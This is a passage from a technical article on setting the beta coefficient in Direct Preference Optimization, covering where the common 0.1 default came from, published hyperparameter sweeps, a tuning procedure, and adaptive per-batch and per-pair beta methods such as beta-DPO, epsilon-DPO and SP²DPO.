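Practitioners sometimes give the usual range for beta as 0.1 to 0.2, but only the lower end has a clear history. Rafailov and colleagues never used 0.2, and neither did the teams that trained Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Llama 3. The range repeated in the libraries extends to 0.5.

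Some projects use 0.2. *CoCoA* (2025), a method for combining a model's own knowledge with retrieved documents, trained Llama 3.1 8B with a beta of 0.2 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The paraphrase-detection study described earlier also chose 0.2 by a narrow margin. EasyDeL, a training library, sets beta to 0.2 in the example that accompanies its DPO configuration.

The Zephyr-style model *zephyr-7b-dpo-full-beta-0.2* on Hugging Face uses a beta of 0.2. Its model card reports an average reward margin of 4.1 on held-out pairs, or about 21 nats after dividing by beta. That is nearly four times the 5.5 nats that correspond to a 75% preference at this beta, so the higher beta did not by itself keep the policy close to the reference model. The card gives no comparison with a beta of 0.1.

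Other researchers include 0.2 as one of several values in a search. *Pre-DPO* (2025) tested DPO with beta at 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. A search that roughly doubles beta at each step will include 0.2 between 0.1 and 0.5, so its inclusion is not a recommendation.

Other coefficients are also easy to mistake for beta. Llama 3's imitation term has a coefficient of 0.2, and *CoCoA* lists an "RPO" coefficient of 0.2 next to its beta of 0.2. In DPO libraries, RPO usually refers to a similar imitation term. An example in Mintlify's copy of TRL's documentation combines three losses with weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 1.0, where the 0.2 belongs to a second preference loss. A reader who saw "0.1" and "0.2" together in one of these recipes could take them for a range, but there is no documented case of this, and *CoCoA* shows that some uses of 0.2 for beta are deliberate. The range of 0.1 to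 0.2 is best regarded as informal practice with no identifiable source.

The difference between 0.1 and 0.2 is in any case small compared with the tenfold gap between Zephyr's paper and its released recipe.

### Defaults and limits in current tools

Most tools still start from 0.1. Mintlify's copy of the TRL documentation lists it as the default. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide to its Tinker training service, recommends starting with 0.1 and a learning rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. Twinkle's *DPO Loss*, the documentation for another training library, uses 0.1 in its example. Anyscale, a cloud computing company, instead uses 0.01 in its sample configuration.

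AWS's *DPO* documentation gives a beta range of 0.001 to 0.1 for SageMaker's serverless tool, whether the user trains a small adapter or the whole model. The range in torchtune's documentation starts at 0.1, so that is the only value the two ranges share. SageMaker's tool cannot be used to reproduce the original summarisation experiment, which used 0.5. The tool's name for the setting, `adam_beta`, can also mislead users, because the Adam optimizer has two beta settings of its own, typically 0.9 and 0.999, which are unrelated to the KL penalty.

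TRL also uses the same field for other losses. According to Mintlify's copy, beta is the reciprocal of a margin with a hinge loss, and the regularisation parameter with IPO. If a user changes the loss and leaves beta at 0.1, that value therefore controls something different.

The documentation is also inconsistent about beta's effect. Mintlify's copy and the main Tinker guide explain that a higher beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model. A second Tinker page from Thinking Machines says only that beta controls "the strength of preference learning", Twinkle's documentation refers to "preference strength", and AWS describes beta as controlling how strongly the model enforces preference rankings. A user who wanted the preference data to change the model more would naturally raise beta after reading any of these last three descriptions, but in the ideal solution a higher beta makes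 the model change less.

These descriptions are misleading but have some basis, since a higher beta does make the predicted preference more confident for the same log-ratio margin. Mintlify's copy links a "stronger preference signal" to a lower beta, presumably because it describes the change in the policy.

The terminology is also confusing, because PyTorch calls beta a "temperature" and AWS calls it an "inverse temperature". Both are defensible. Beta acts as a temperature in the formula for the optimal policy, where it divides the reward, and as an inverse temperature in the DPO loss, where it multiplies the log-ratio margin.

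### Why people kept using it

Copying is the best-documented explanation. PyTorch and Cerebras both credit TRL, Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr with TRL, and Ivison and colleagues say they followed Zephyr. The projects also shared people. Leandro von Werra, listed first in the usual citation for TRL, is an author of the Zephyr paper, and Lambert is an author of both the Zephyr and Tülu 2 papers. The Zephyr team probably took 0.1 from the original paper or from TRL's example, but this is an inference.

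The success of Zephyr and Tülu 2 explains why others copied their recipes, but it is weak evidence for their choice of beta. Each recipe combined a good base model, UltraFeedback, a low learning rate and a beta of 0.1, and the developers did not report results from changing beta alone.

Researchers may also have kept 0.1 so that their DPO baselines would match published ones, though this reason does not appear in any of the recipes described here. Runs with the same beta are still not comparable if their learning rates differ by a factor of 20. *Pre-DPO* instead tunes each method separately to make the comparison fair.

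Finally, 0.1 may have lasted because it rarely fails badly. Tülu 2 trained stably with it at three model sizes, and in the later PPO comparison on HH-RLHF, moving beta between 0.05 and 0.2 hardly changed DPO's score. People have little reason to look for a better value when the default gives tolerable results, especially when each trial requires another training run. But these results don't show that 0.1 is the best value in any of those settings, and Lambert writes in a book chapter that the optimal beta depends on the model and the data.

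In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) criticise developers' general habit of reusing published settings on models and datasets they were not tuned for, on the implicit assumption that the settings will transfer. In their experiments, combinations of learning rate and beta did not transfer reliably between model sizes or between preference datasets. The grid they ran on every model used betas of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, so it did not include 0.1.

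## Choosing a fixed beta

Since 2024, several groups have compared versions of the same model trained at different values of beta. On chat benchmarks, models trained with beta well below 0.1 have usually scored higher. The best value varies with the task, the learning rate and the reference model, and in some experiments it was 0.1 or more.

### Sweeps on UltraFeedback

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested several values of beta on two SFT models with 7 billion parameters, the Mistral 7B model that Hugging Face trained into Zephyr and the Llama 2 model behind Tülu 2. They trained on UltraFeedback with the Zephyr paper's recipe, and ran a similar sweep on Qwen2-1.5B. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent. GPT-4 wrote the baseline responses and judged the comparisons.

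| Beta | Mistral 7B | Tülu 2 7B | Qwen2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 4.82 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 4.75 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 5.00 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 5.89 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 4.91 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate | 5.52 |
| 0.001 | Not reported | Not reported | Degenerate |

All three models did best at a beta of 0.01 or 0.02, scoring 1.1 to 2.2 points higher than at 0.1. These differences are small on a scale of 100, but large compared with the gains from DPO at the default of 0.1. Tülu 2 gained 0.9 points from DPO at 0.1 and 2.0 points at 0.02, while Qwen2 gained nothing at 0.1.

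The best beta can also be close to a bad one. Halving beta from 0.02 to 0.01 dropped Tülu 2 from its best score to below the SFT model's, and halving it again produced a degenerate model. Mistral's score fell 3.9 points when beta went from 0.01 to 0.005.

Liu and colleagues report no error estimates for these scores. On the same benchmark, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) report standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.7 points for scores between 11% and 16% in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. If two scores each have an independent error of 0.7 points, their difference has an error of about 1 point. Mistral's 2.2-point gain is about twice that, while Tülu 2's 1.1-point gain could easily be chance. The agreement between the three models is more convincing than any single result.

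Liu and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss in each run, whereas Zephyr's developers used the final one. Choosing checkpoints by validation loss may have protected the low-beta runs from some of the damage of training too long, so a developer who always keeps the last checkpoint may need a higher beta.

The choice of beta can decide whether DPO beats another method, although Rafailov and colleagues claim that DPO needs little tuning. The original Zephyr, trained with DPO at a beta of 0.1, scored 13.4 on AlpacaEval 2, and the same SFT model reached 16.25 with a beta of 0.01. ORPO, a preference method without a reference model, scored 14.7 in a comparable setting, which is higher than the first DPO score and lower than the second.

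Lowering beta made responses longer because it made the model less likely to produce the token that ends a response. Of the tokens that DPO made less likely, this one fell furthest in probability. At a beta of 0.01, the Mistral model's average response length was 359, compared with 205 before DPO. Liu and colleagues found that lower betas also produced more extreme changes in the probabilities of a small set of tokens, and they suggest that this makes the model unstable. The KL penalty applies to whole responses, so it does not prevent very large changes to a few tokens.

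### Tuning the learning rate for each beta

Gorbatovski and colleagues searched over beta and the learning rate together to avoid favouring whichever beta suits a single learning rate. For DPO, they tried six betas from 0.001 to 0.1 on Llama and Mistral models, and six from 0.001 to 0.2 on Qwen models. They tested each beta with three or four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶.

They also tuned several other losses, including IPO and SimPO. SimPO has no reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, so its beta is on a different scale from DPO's. For one pair, its loss is:

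L_SimPO = −log σ((β / |y_c|) · log π_θ(y_c | x) − (β / |y_r|) · log π_θ(y_r | x) − γ)

The extra constant γ is the margin by which the chosen response's reward must exceed the rejected response's. The table gives the best settings for each model and task.

| Model | Task | DPO beta | DPO learning rate | IPO beta | SimPO beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Reddit summaries | 0.05 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 | 0.5 |
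| Llama 3.2 3B | Chat | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 0.003 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | Chat | 0.005 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.05 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Mathematics | 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.005 | 20 |

The best DPO beta ranges from 0.003 to 0.1. The task seems to matter at least as much as the model, since the same 3-billion-parameter Llama needed 0.05 for summaries and 0.01 for chat. The chat models were trained on UltraFeedback, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and again did best with values far below 0.1.

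On mathematics, the default beta worked best for the 7-billion-parameter model, ahead of 0.2 and smaller values. Scores were the share of correct answers on six sets of problems, so they could not be affected by a judge's preference for long or confident responses. DPO raised this model's average from 22.2% after SFT to 30.2%. With a beta of 0.05, it raised the 14-billion-parameter model's average from 24.0% to 32.8%.

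The tuned chat models also improved a great deal. Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate rose from 10.3% to 26.8%. However, the paper's tables list only the winning settings, so they do not show how much worse the models would have scored at the default beta of 0.1. Both Llama chat models did best at the highest learning rate tested and Mistral at the lowest, so a better combination may exist outside the grid.

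Mistral 7B did best at a beta of 0.005 in this study, although Liu and colleagues had found that value clearly too low for a similar model. The length of training is a likely reason. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained for one epoch with a batch size of 128, or about 480 updates, while Liu and colleagues trained for three epochs with a batch size of 32, or about 5,700 updates. A looser constraint can work if training stops before the policy has moved very far from the reference model.

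At such low values, the learning rate and number of updates may limit the policy's movement, rather than beta. With a beta of 0.003, a 75% preference requires a log-ratio margin of about 370 nats, more than twice the largest average margin in Kruzhilov's sweep. A short run will probably end long before reaching that margin.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also plotted AlpacaEval 2 scores against the learning rate divided by beta. For each method, the curves for the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models had similar shapes, with small horizontal shifts. This makes sense with an adaptive optimizer, since a higher learning rate and a lower beta both let the policy move further. The ratio may therefore help to carry settings from a small model to a larger one on the same data, but it doesn't carry over between tasks. The best ratio was about 0.000005 for the smaller Qwen model on mathematics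 and more than 60 times higher, at 0.00033, for the larger Llama model on chat.

### A sweep on nursing notes

Results from specialised fields are scarcer and often weaker. In *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise*, Fan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used 21,210 preference pairs to train Mistral 7B to rewrite informal intensive-care notes in a standard professional form. They compared three values of beta by perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Lower perplexity usually indicates more fluent writing.

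| Setting | Perplexity (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| SFT on 500 examples | 15.19 ± 3.12 |
| Beta 0.01 | 14.20 ± 2.95 |
| Beta 0.05 | 13.98 ± 2.87 |
| Beta 0.1 | 14.12 ± 2.91 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that 0.05 is a robust optimum because it was the only setting whose improvement over SFT passed their corrected significance test. They did not test the three betas against one another. The perplexities at 0.05 and 0.1 differ by 0.14, about a twentieth of the standard deviation across notes, and perplexity does not measure clinical accuracy. The paper is also inconsistent about which model it evaluated. Its methods section gives a beta of 0.1, but the perplexity in its main results matches the run at 0.05. All three values worked about equally well on this measure, so the study gives little reason to prefer one.

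### Stronger reference models

Liu and colleagues also tried more capable models as the reference but still trained the original SFT models. The table gives the best AlpacaEval 2 score for each combination and the beta that produced it.

| Policy | Reference model | Best beta | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Its own SFT model | 0.01 | 16.25 |
| Mistral 7B | The DPO model trained at 0.01 | 1 | 16.75 |
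| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 1 | 20.25 |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.01 | 15.37 |
| Tülu 2 7B | Its own SFT model | 0.02 | 10.46 |
| Tülu 2 7B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 1 | 11.17 |
| Tülu 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 1 | 7.85 |

When a stronger reference model helped, the best beta was 1, ten times the default. The DPO loss may explain this. Suppose the stronger model's log-probability is 5 nats higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one, and the policy's is only 2 nats higher. The log-ratio margin is the policy's gap minus the reference model's, or −3. With beta at 1, this pair has a logistic weight of 0.95, which falls to 0.05 once the policy's gap reaches 8 nats. Training therefore moves the policy's gap to about the reference model's and a little beyond. With beta at 0.01, the weight falls only from 0.51 to 0.49 over the same range, so the reference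 model has almost no influence.

A large beta therefore makes the policy learn from the reference model's preferences as well as from the labels. This helps only if those preferences are good and the policy can reproduce them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the policy and reference model need to be similar, since each policy gained most from a reference model of its own family. Even the best result was slightly below the reference model's score of 20.55. Developers who can run and modify the stronger model may get better results by starting from it.

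### The case for keeping 0.1

These sweeps don't show that 0.1 is a bad value for a first run. That value improved Liu and colleagues' two larger models, did not measurably harm the smallest, and was the best setting in one of the mathematics experiments. Lower values often raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by only a point or two.

Setting beta somewhat too high usually loses part of the improvement, while setting it somewhat too low can leave the model worse than before training. A developer who lacks the resources to evaluate several runs properly therefore has good reason to err towards a higher beta.

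The choice of benchmark also favours low values of beta. AlpacaEval 2 measures which response a GPT-4 judge prefers, and UltraFeedback's labels also come from GPT-4. A policy that moves further towards those labels can score higher without becoming more useful in other ways. Interconnects noted soon after Zephyr's release that DPO on UltraFeedback keeps raising scores on this kind of evaluation. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether their chat models lost other abilities as beta fell. Tülu 2's multilingual performance dropped even at a beta of 0.1.

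These arguments justify starting at 0.1, but they are weaker reasons not to test other values. For Tülu 2 and Qwen2, staying at 0.1 would have given up more than half of the available gain in chat scores. A lower value is worth trying whenever the developer can also check whether the model has lost abilities.

### A tuning procedure

The procedure below assumes standard DPO with summed log-ratios, an adaptive optimizer such as AdamW, and the starting model as the reference. Length-normalised DPO needs a different range of beta values.

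1. Evaluate the SFT model on every measure that will later decide between runs.
2. Train a first model with beta at 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the combination in the Zephyr paper and Tülu 2.
3. Train further models with beta at 0.03 and 0.01. At each of the three betas, try learning rates of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶. Keep the data, batch size and number of epochs the same.
4. If the best result is at the edge of the grid, extend the grid in that direction. Try 0.3 if 0.1 did best or if every run damaged other abilities, and 0.003 if 0.01 did best without such damage.
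5. Otherwise, try one more value next to the best one, such as 0.02 or 0.05.
6. Repeat the best two settings with a different random seed, and compare them on prompts that played no part in the search.

Nine runs may take too much compute. Each of Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs took three to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, so nine such runs would use 9 to 18 GPU-days. If there is only enough compute to try one alternative to 0.1 on a chat model, 0.02 is a good candidate. In Liu and colleagues' sweep, it was the best value for two models and within 0.2 points of the best for the third.

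The beta values in a sweep should be evenly spaced by ratio, because the target log-ratio margin is inversely proportional to beta. *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, a set of experiments from Hugging Face, shows the drawback of equal steps. It compared DPO, IPO and KTO (which can learn from separate ratings of single responses) on two combinations of model and dataset, with a fixed learning rate. It tested betas from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, plus 0.01, which the developers added because they had found it could be effective. This left a gap between 0.01 and 0.1, where many of the best values in later sweeps lie.

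A very fine search is unnecessary. For DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues' best combination of beta and learning rate scored 26.8%, and their three best averaged 26.2%. Differences of this size are hard to distinguish from noise.

#### What to measure

The DPO loss cannot be used to rank runs with different betas, because beta itself changes the loss. Accuracy at ranking held-out pairs can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues measured how often the policy gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. For Tülu 2, this rose from 46% at a beta of 0.1 to 68% at 0.005, even though the model was degenerate at the lower beta. The implicit reward still ranked 75% of pairs correctly there. Choosing between runs therefore requires generating text from each model.

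One can estimate the KL divergence by sampling a response from the policy for each held-out prompt and averaging the log-ratios. The sampling temperature should be 1, with no restriction to the most likely tokens, since other settings change the distribution and bias the estimate. The average per token is also useful, because responses may get longer as beta falls.

The main measure of quality should be the win rate against the SFT model on prompts outside the training data. If a language model is the judge, it should see each pair in both orders, and adjusting for response length or recording it separately will show whether the policy is winning by writing more. A win rate near 50% on 800 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so two runs that differ by one point need a direct comparison on many more prompts.

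Tests of unrelated abilities should cover what the preference data leave out, such as mathematics, factual questions, code or other languages. Before they see the results, developers should decide how large a drop in scores they will accept. They should also read some responses from each run and count how many reach the length limit without ending. DPO at low beta can suppress the token that ends a response, so a rise in that count is an early sign of trouble.

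Among the runs that pass these tests and have a win rate statistically indistinguishable from the best, a sensible choice is the one with the lowest KL divergence from the reference model. Among these runs, moving further from the reference model adds risk without measurably improving the win rate.

### Approximating other betas without retraining

Decoding-time realignment uses an already trained model to preview other values of beta. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) restates the result behind this method and credits it to a 2024 paper by another team.

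The optimal policy for a given beta is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Its ratio to the reference model is therefore proportional to exp(r/β), and raising that ratio to a power λ gives exp(λr/β). This is the factor for a beta of β/λ, so:

π*_(β/λ)(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [π*_β(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]^λ

The formula no longer contains the reward and depends only on the two models. The table applies it to the earlier example of three responses with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, starting from the optimal policy for a beta of 1.

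| λ | Equivalent beta | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite (reference model) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

A λ between 0 and 1 produces a policy between the two models, equivalent to a higher beta, while a λ above 1 extrapolates beyond the trained model, equivalent to a lower beta. For a model trained with a beta of 0.1, a λ of 0.5 corresponds to a beta of 0.2, and a λ of 5 to a beta of 0.02.

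No one can apply the formula to every possible response of a real language model, so the method applies it one token at a time. At each step, both models compute their logits, the scores that the softmax turns into token probabilities. The next token then comes from the softmax of:

λ · (logits of the trained model) + (1 − λ) · (logits of the reference model)

Mixing the logits is exact for responses of one token but only approximate for longer ones. Suppose the first token is either A or B, with reference probabilities of 50% each. After A, the response ends in one of two equally likely ways, with rewards of 2 and 0. After B, there is only one ending, with a reward of 1. The optimal policy for a beta of 1 chooses A 61% of the time. For a beta of 0.5, the exact optimum chooses A 79% of the time, but mixing the logits with λ = 2 gives only 70%. A lower beta makes the good ending after A much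 more likely, which makes A a better first token, and the mixture does not fully account for this.

The result also assumes that the trained model is the optimal policy for its beta. Real runs stop early or overshoot, so λ is better understood as scaling what the model has learned than as converting exactly between betas. Extrapolation also magnifies mistakes. If training has wrongly reduced a token's logit by 3 relative to the reference model, a λ of 2 reduces it by 6, which can be especially harmful when that token ends the response.

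Mixing requires both models to share a vocabulary and roughly doubles the computation for each generated token, which is acceptable when searching for a beta. A developer can train one model at 0.1, generate responses at several values of λ, and measure the KL divergence, win rate and other abilities for each. If performance improves as λ rises above 1, the next training run should use a lower beta. Improvement as λ falls below 1 means training has probably moved the policy too far. The developer still needs to train a model at the new beta, unless they are willing to run both models in deployment.

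Lee and colleagues use the same approximation during training, with λ slightly above and below 1, to estimate how a small change in beta would affect each preference pair.

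## Changing beta by batch or by preference pair

A preference dataset can contain both pairs whose responses are almost equally good and pairs in which one response is plainly bad. Since 2024, several research groups have argued that no single beta suits such a mixture, and have proposed adjusting beta during training or setting it separately for each pair.

### The data-gap experiment

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) argued for changing beta in *β-DPO*, using two versions of the HH-RLHF dialogue data. The "low gap" version kept the original pairs, whose responses are often of similar quality. The "high gap" version kept the chosen responses but replaced each rejected response with one written by a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B model. The team trained Pythia models on each version for one epoch at several values of beta, then used GPT-4 to compare the models' responses with the dataset's chosen responses.

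Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cut Pythia-1.4B's win rate from 42% to 33% when the paired responses were closely matched. When they were widely separated, a higher beta tended to help. Wu and colleagues conclude that closely matched pairs are informative and need a low beta, while easy pairs cause overfitting unless beta is high.

The DPO loss may plausibly explain this. A pair loses nearly all its influence once its reward margin reaches about 4, which corresponds to a log-ratio difference of 40 nats when beta is 0.1 but only 8 nats when beta is 0.5. Easy pairs therefore move the policy less far from the reference model when beta is higher.

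However, the experiment changed more than the size of the gap. In the high-gap data, the chosen and rejected responses come from different sources, so the policy can separate them by learning each source's style. Like the sweeps described earlier, the results show that different datasets need different fixed values of beta, but not that varying beta within a dataset works better than a good compromise value.

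### Beta-DPO: one beta per batch

Beta-DPO uses the policy's own reward margins to judge how far apart the responses in a batch are. For each pair i, it computes the reward margin Mᵢ with a fixed baseline value β₀, usually 0.1. The beta for the batch is then:

β_batch = β₀ · [1 + α · (average Mᵢ − M₀)]

M₀ is the threshold for a typical margin. Beta rises above 0.1 when the batch's average margin is above M₀ and falls below 0.1 when the average is lower. α controls how strongly beta responds to the difference, and setting it to 0 gives standard DPO.

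Margins grow during training, so the threshold is a moving average. After each batch, it becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the batch's average margin. The published algorithm updates the threshold first and then computes beta.

Suppose α is 0.6, the threshold is 1.0 and a batch has an average margin of 2.0. The threshold rises to 1.1, and beta becomes 0.1 × [1 + 0.6 × (2.0 − 1.1)], or 0.154. If the next batch has an average margin of 0.5, the threshold falls to 1.04 and beta to about 0.068.

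Beta-DPO also filters out unusual pairs, because a few extreme margins could distort the average. It gives each pair a weight from a normal distribution centred on the threshold, with a standard deviation that is also a moving average. It then draws 80% of the batch at random according to these weights, or about 51 pairs from a batch of 64. A pair two standard deviations from the threshold has about 14% of the weight of a pair at the threshold. Very large margins suggest pairs that have little left to teach, and very negative ones suggest labelling errors. (The example above assumes that filtering leaves the batch's average unchanged.)

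Wu and colleagues tested the two parts separately on the original HH-RLHF data. The table gives GPT-4 win rates against the dataset's chosen responses.

| Method | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, beta 0.1 | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| Changing beta only | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| Filtering only | 29.0% | 53.4% |
| Both (beta-DPO) | 30.2% | 57.1% |

For the smaller model, most of the gain came from filtering. The paper reports improvements of more than 10%, but these are relative. The larger model gained 5.6 percentage points, and 3.7 of those came from changing beta alone.

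Fixing the threshold at 5, 7 and 10 gave win rates of 55.6%, 53.2% and 56.8%, compared with 57.1% for the moving average. This suggests that the details of the adjustment matter less than the method implies. The lack of a smooth trend also suggests noise of a couple of points. A threshold of 10 is hard to reconcile with the formula, because with α at 0.6, any batch with an average margin below about 8.3 would get a negative beta, which would reverse the direction of training. Either the margins were very large or the code limits beta in a way that the formula does not show.

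The same problem is more serious when beta varies by pair, since individual margins vary more than batch averages. With a threshold of 1 and α at 0.6, a pair with a reward margin of −2 would get a beta of −0.08. Wu and colleagues tried this per-pair version on mixtures of the two datasets and found it unstable. When 10% of the data was high-gap, it won 49.2% of comparisons, compared with 50.2% for a fixed beta and 57.7% for the batch version. With 40% high-gap data, the win rates were 16.8%, 29.2% and 34.9%, respectively.

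### Epsilon-DPO: testing a slightly different beta

Lee and colleagues vary beta by pair without relying on the size of the reward margin. Their method, epsilon-DPO, uses the approximation used in decoding-time realignment to estimate whether a slightly lower or higher beta would help the policy separate the two responses.

1. Take the current beta and a small number ε, such as 0.01. Calculate a lower value, β/(1 + ε), and a higher one, β/(1 − ε). With beta at 0.01, these are about 0.0099 and 0.0101.
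2. Estimate the policy at the lower beta by mixing logits: (1 + ε) times the policy's logits minus ε times the reference model's. For the higher beta, use (1 − ε) times the policy's logits plus ε times the reference model's. DPO already runs both models on these responses, so no extra model passes are necessary.
3. For each pair, compute the log of the chosen response's probability divided by the rejected response's, under the current policy and the two estimates.
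4. If this number rises steadily as beta falls, use the lower beta for the pair. If it rises steadily as beta increases, use the higher beta. Otherwise, leave beta unchanged.
5. Update the policy with the DPO loss, using each pair's own beta. Then set the current beta to the average of the values used in the batch.

Each adjustment is only about 1%, but they compound. Suppose 80 of the 128 pairs in a batch call for a lower beta, 30 for a higher one and 18 for no change. Beta then falls by 0.4%, from 0.01 to 0.00996. If every batch gave the same result, beta would be about 0.0016 after 480 updates.

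For a very small ε, calculus shows what the test measures. Let K(y) be the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions, summed over the positions in response y. Differentiating the mixed softmax gives the rate at which a response's log-probability changes as the weight on the policy's logits increases from 1:

rate of change = log-ratio of y − K(y)

The method therefore lowers beta when the log-ratio margin is greater than K(chosen) − K(rejected), and raises it when the margin is smaller. Suppose the sums K(chosen) and K(rejected) are 3 and 4 nats, so their difference is −1. A pair with a margin of 7 nats then gets a lower beta, and a pair with a margin of −4 nats gets a higher one.

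This is the opposite of what beta-DPO does. Lee and colleagues confirmed on HH-RLHF that the pairs for which epsilon-DPO raised beta had smaller reward margins on average. They argue that a large margin does not reliably indicate a large quality gap. In one of their examples, a user asks about the singer Bessie Smith. The chosen response only offers links while the rejected one attempts a biography, so the label looks close to a mistake. The pair had a very large margin, so beta-DPO would raise its beta, while epsilon-DPO lowers it. This is an extreme case, so it does not establish which rule is usually right.

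The main experiments started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The preference data were the models' own responses to UltraFeedback prompts, ranked by a separate preference model. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, both chat benchmarks that use a language model as judge. The Mistral result for beta-DPO comes from Wu and colleagues.

| Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
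|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 26.8% | 24.9% | 16.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Beta-DPO | 23.6% | 20.4% | Not reported |
| Mistral 7B | Epsilon-DPO | 35.6% | 29.6% | 17.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Beta-DPO | 43.4% | 38.2% | Not reported |
| Llama 3 8B | Epsilon-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% | 36.7% |

Epsilon-DPO gained 6 to 9 points over DPO on the length-adjusted measure. On Arena-Hard, it gained 4 points for Llama but less than 1 for Mistral, where several other preference methods did better.

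### Why the methods disagree about a higher beta

Wu and colleagues raise beta to make training more conservative, whereas Lee and colleagues say that raising it strengthens the training signal. Both can be right at different stages of training. The table shows the gradient weight of a pair, beta × σ(−reward margin), at two values of beta.

| Log-ratio margin | Weight with beta at 0.03 | Weight with beta at 0.3 |
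|---|---|---|
| −10 nats | 0.017 | 0.286 |
| 0 nats | 0.015 | 0.150 |
| 10 nats | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| 20 nats | 0.011 | 0.0007 |

At the start of training, the pair with the higher beta has ten times the influence of the other. The two have equal influence at a margin of about 10 nats, and by 20 nats the pair with the lower beta has about 14 times the influence. A higher beta therefore gives a pair more influence early in training, but that influence fades sooner.

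An adaptive optimizer such as AdamW does not remove this effect, because a per-pair beta changes how much influence each pair has relative to the others in the same batch.

### SP²DPO: beta chosen before training

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP²DPO*, use language models to set beta for every pair before training starts. Three models (Qwen-Max, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) read the prompt and both responses. Each rates the size of the difference between the responses from 0 to 1, and its confidence that the difference is real and the label justified. The two ratings determine beta:

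βᵢ = 0.03 + 0.27 × size × confidence

A difference of 0.8 with a confidence of 0.9 gives a beta of 0.22. The default version asks each model three times with different prompts, takes the median of the products, and averages the resulting betas across models. Training is otherwise standard DPO, so the method adds no overhead there. But rating each of the 59,960 UltraFeedback pairs nine times takes about 540,000 model calls.

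He and colleagues want clear failures, such as unsafe or false answers, to shape the model more than matters of style. They say a larger beta enforces a preference more strongly, which is true early in training, but in the ideal solution a larger beta also limits how far the policy moves. Suppose people would choose the better response 95% of the time for a clear pair and 55% for a doubtful one. With a fixed beta of 0.1, the target log-ratio margins are 29 and 2 nats. With a beta of 0.3 for the clear pair and 0.03 for the doubtful one, the targets are about 10 and 7 nats, which removes most of the distinction the method is meant to strengthen.

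He and colleagues also prove that no fixed set of loss weights can reproduce the effect of different betas. A weight multiplies a pair's gradient by the same number throughout training, while the effect of changing beta depends on the pair's current margin.

The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The random control draws each pair's beta uniformly between 0.03 and 0.3.

| Model | Before DPO | Random beta | Best fixed beta | SP²DPO, default | SP²DPO, best version |
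|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.81% | 6.02% | 7.45% | 6.82% | 7.55% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.96% | 39.35% | 41.08% | 41.02% | 42.15% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 13.68% | Not reported | 32.57% | Not reported | 31.23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.65% | 32.02% | 34.80% | 34.19% | 34.19% |

The default version scored slightly below the best fixed beta on all three models where He and colleagues report it. The best version beat the best fixed beta on two of four models, by 0.10 and 1.07 points, but they picked it from many combinations of annotator and prompt using the same benchmark. They picked the fixed beta from only three values, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which leaves out everything below 0.1, where the earlier UltraFeedback sweeps found the best results.

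SP²DPO beat the random control, which suggests that the ratings carry some useful information. A better control would shuffle the method's own betas among the pairs, because random values between 0.03 and 0.3 may have a different average from the method's betas.

### MixDPO: beta as a random variable

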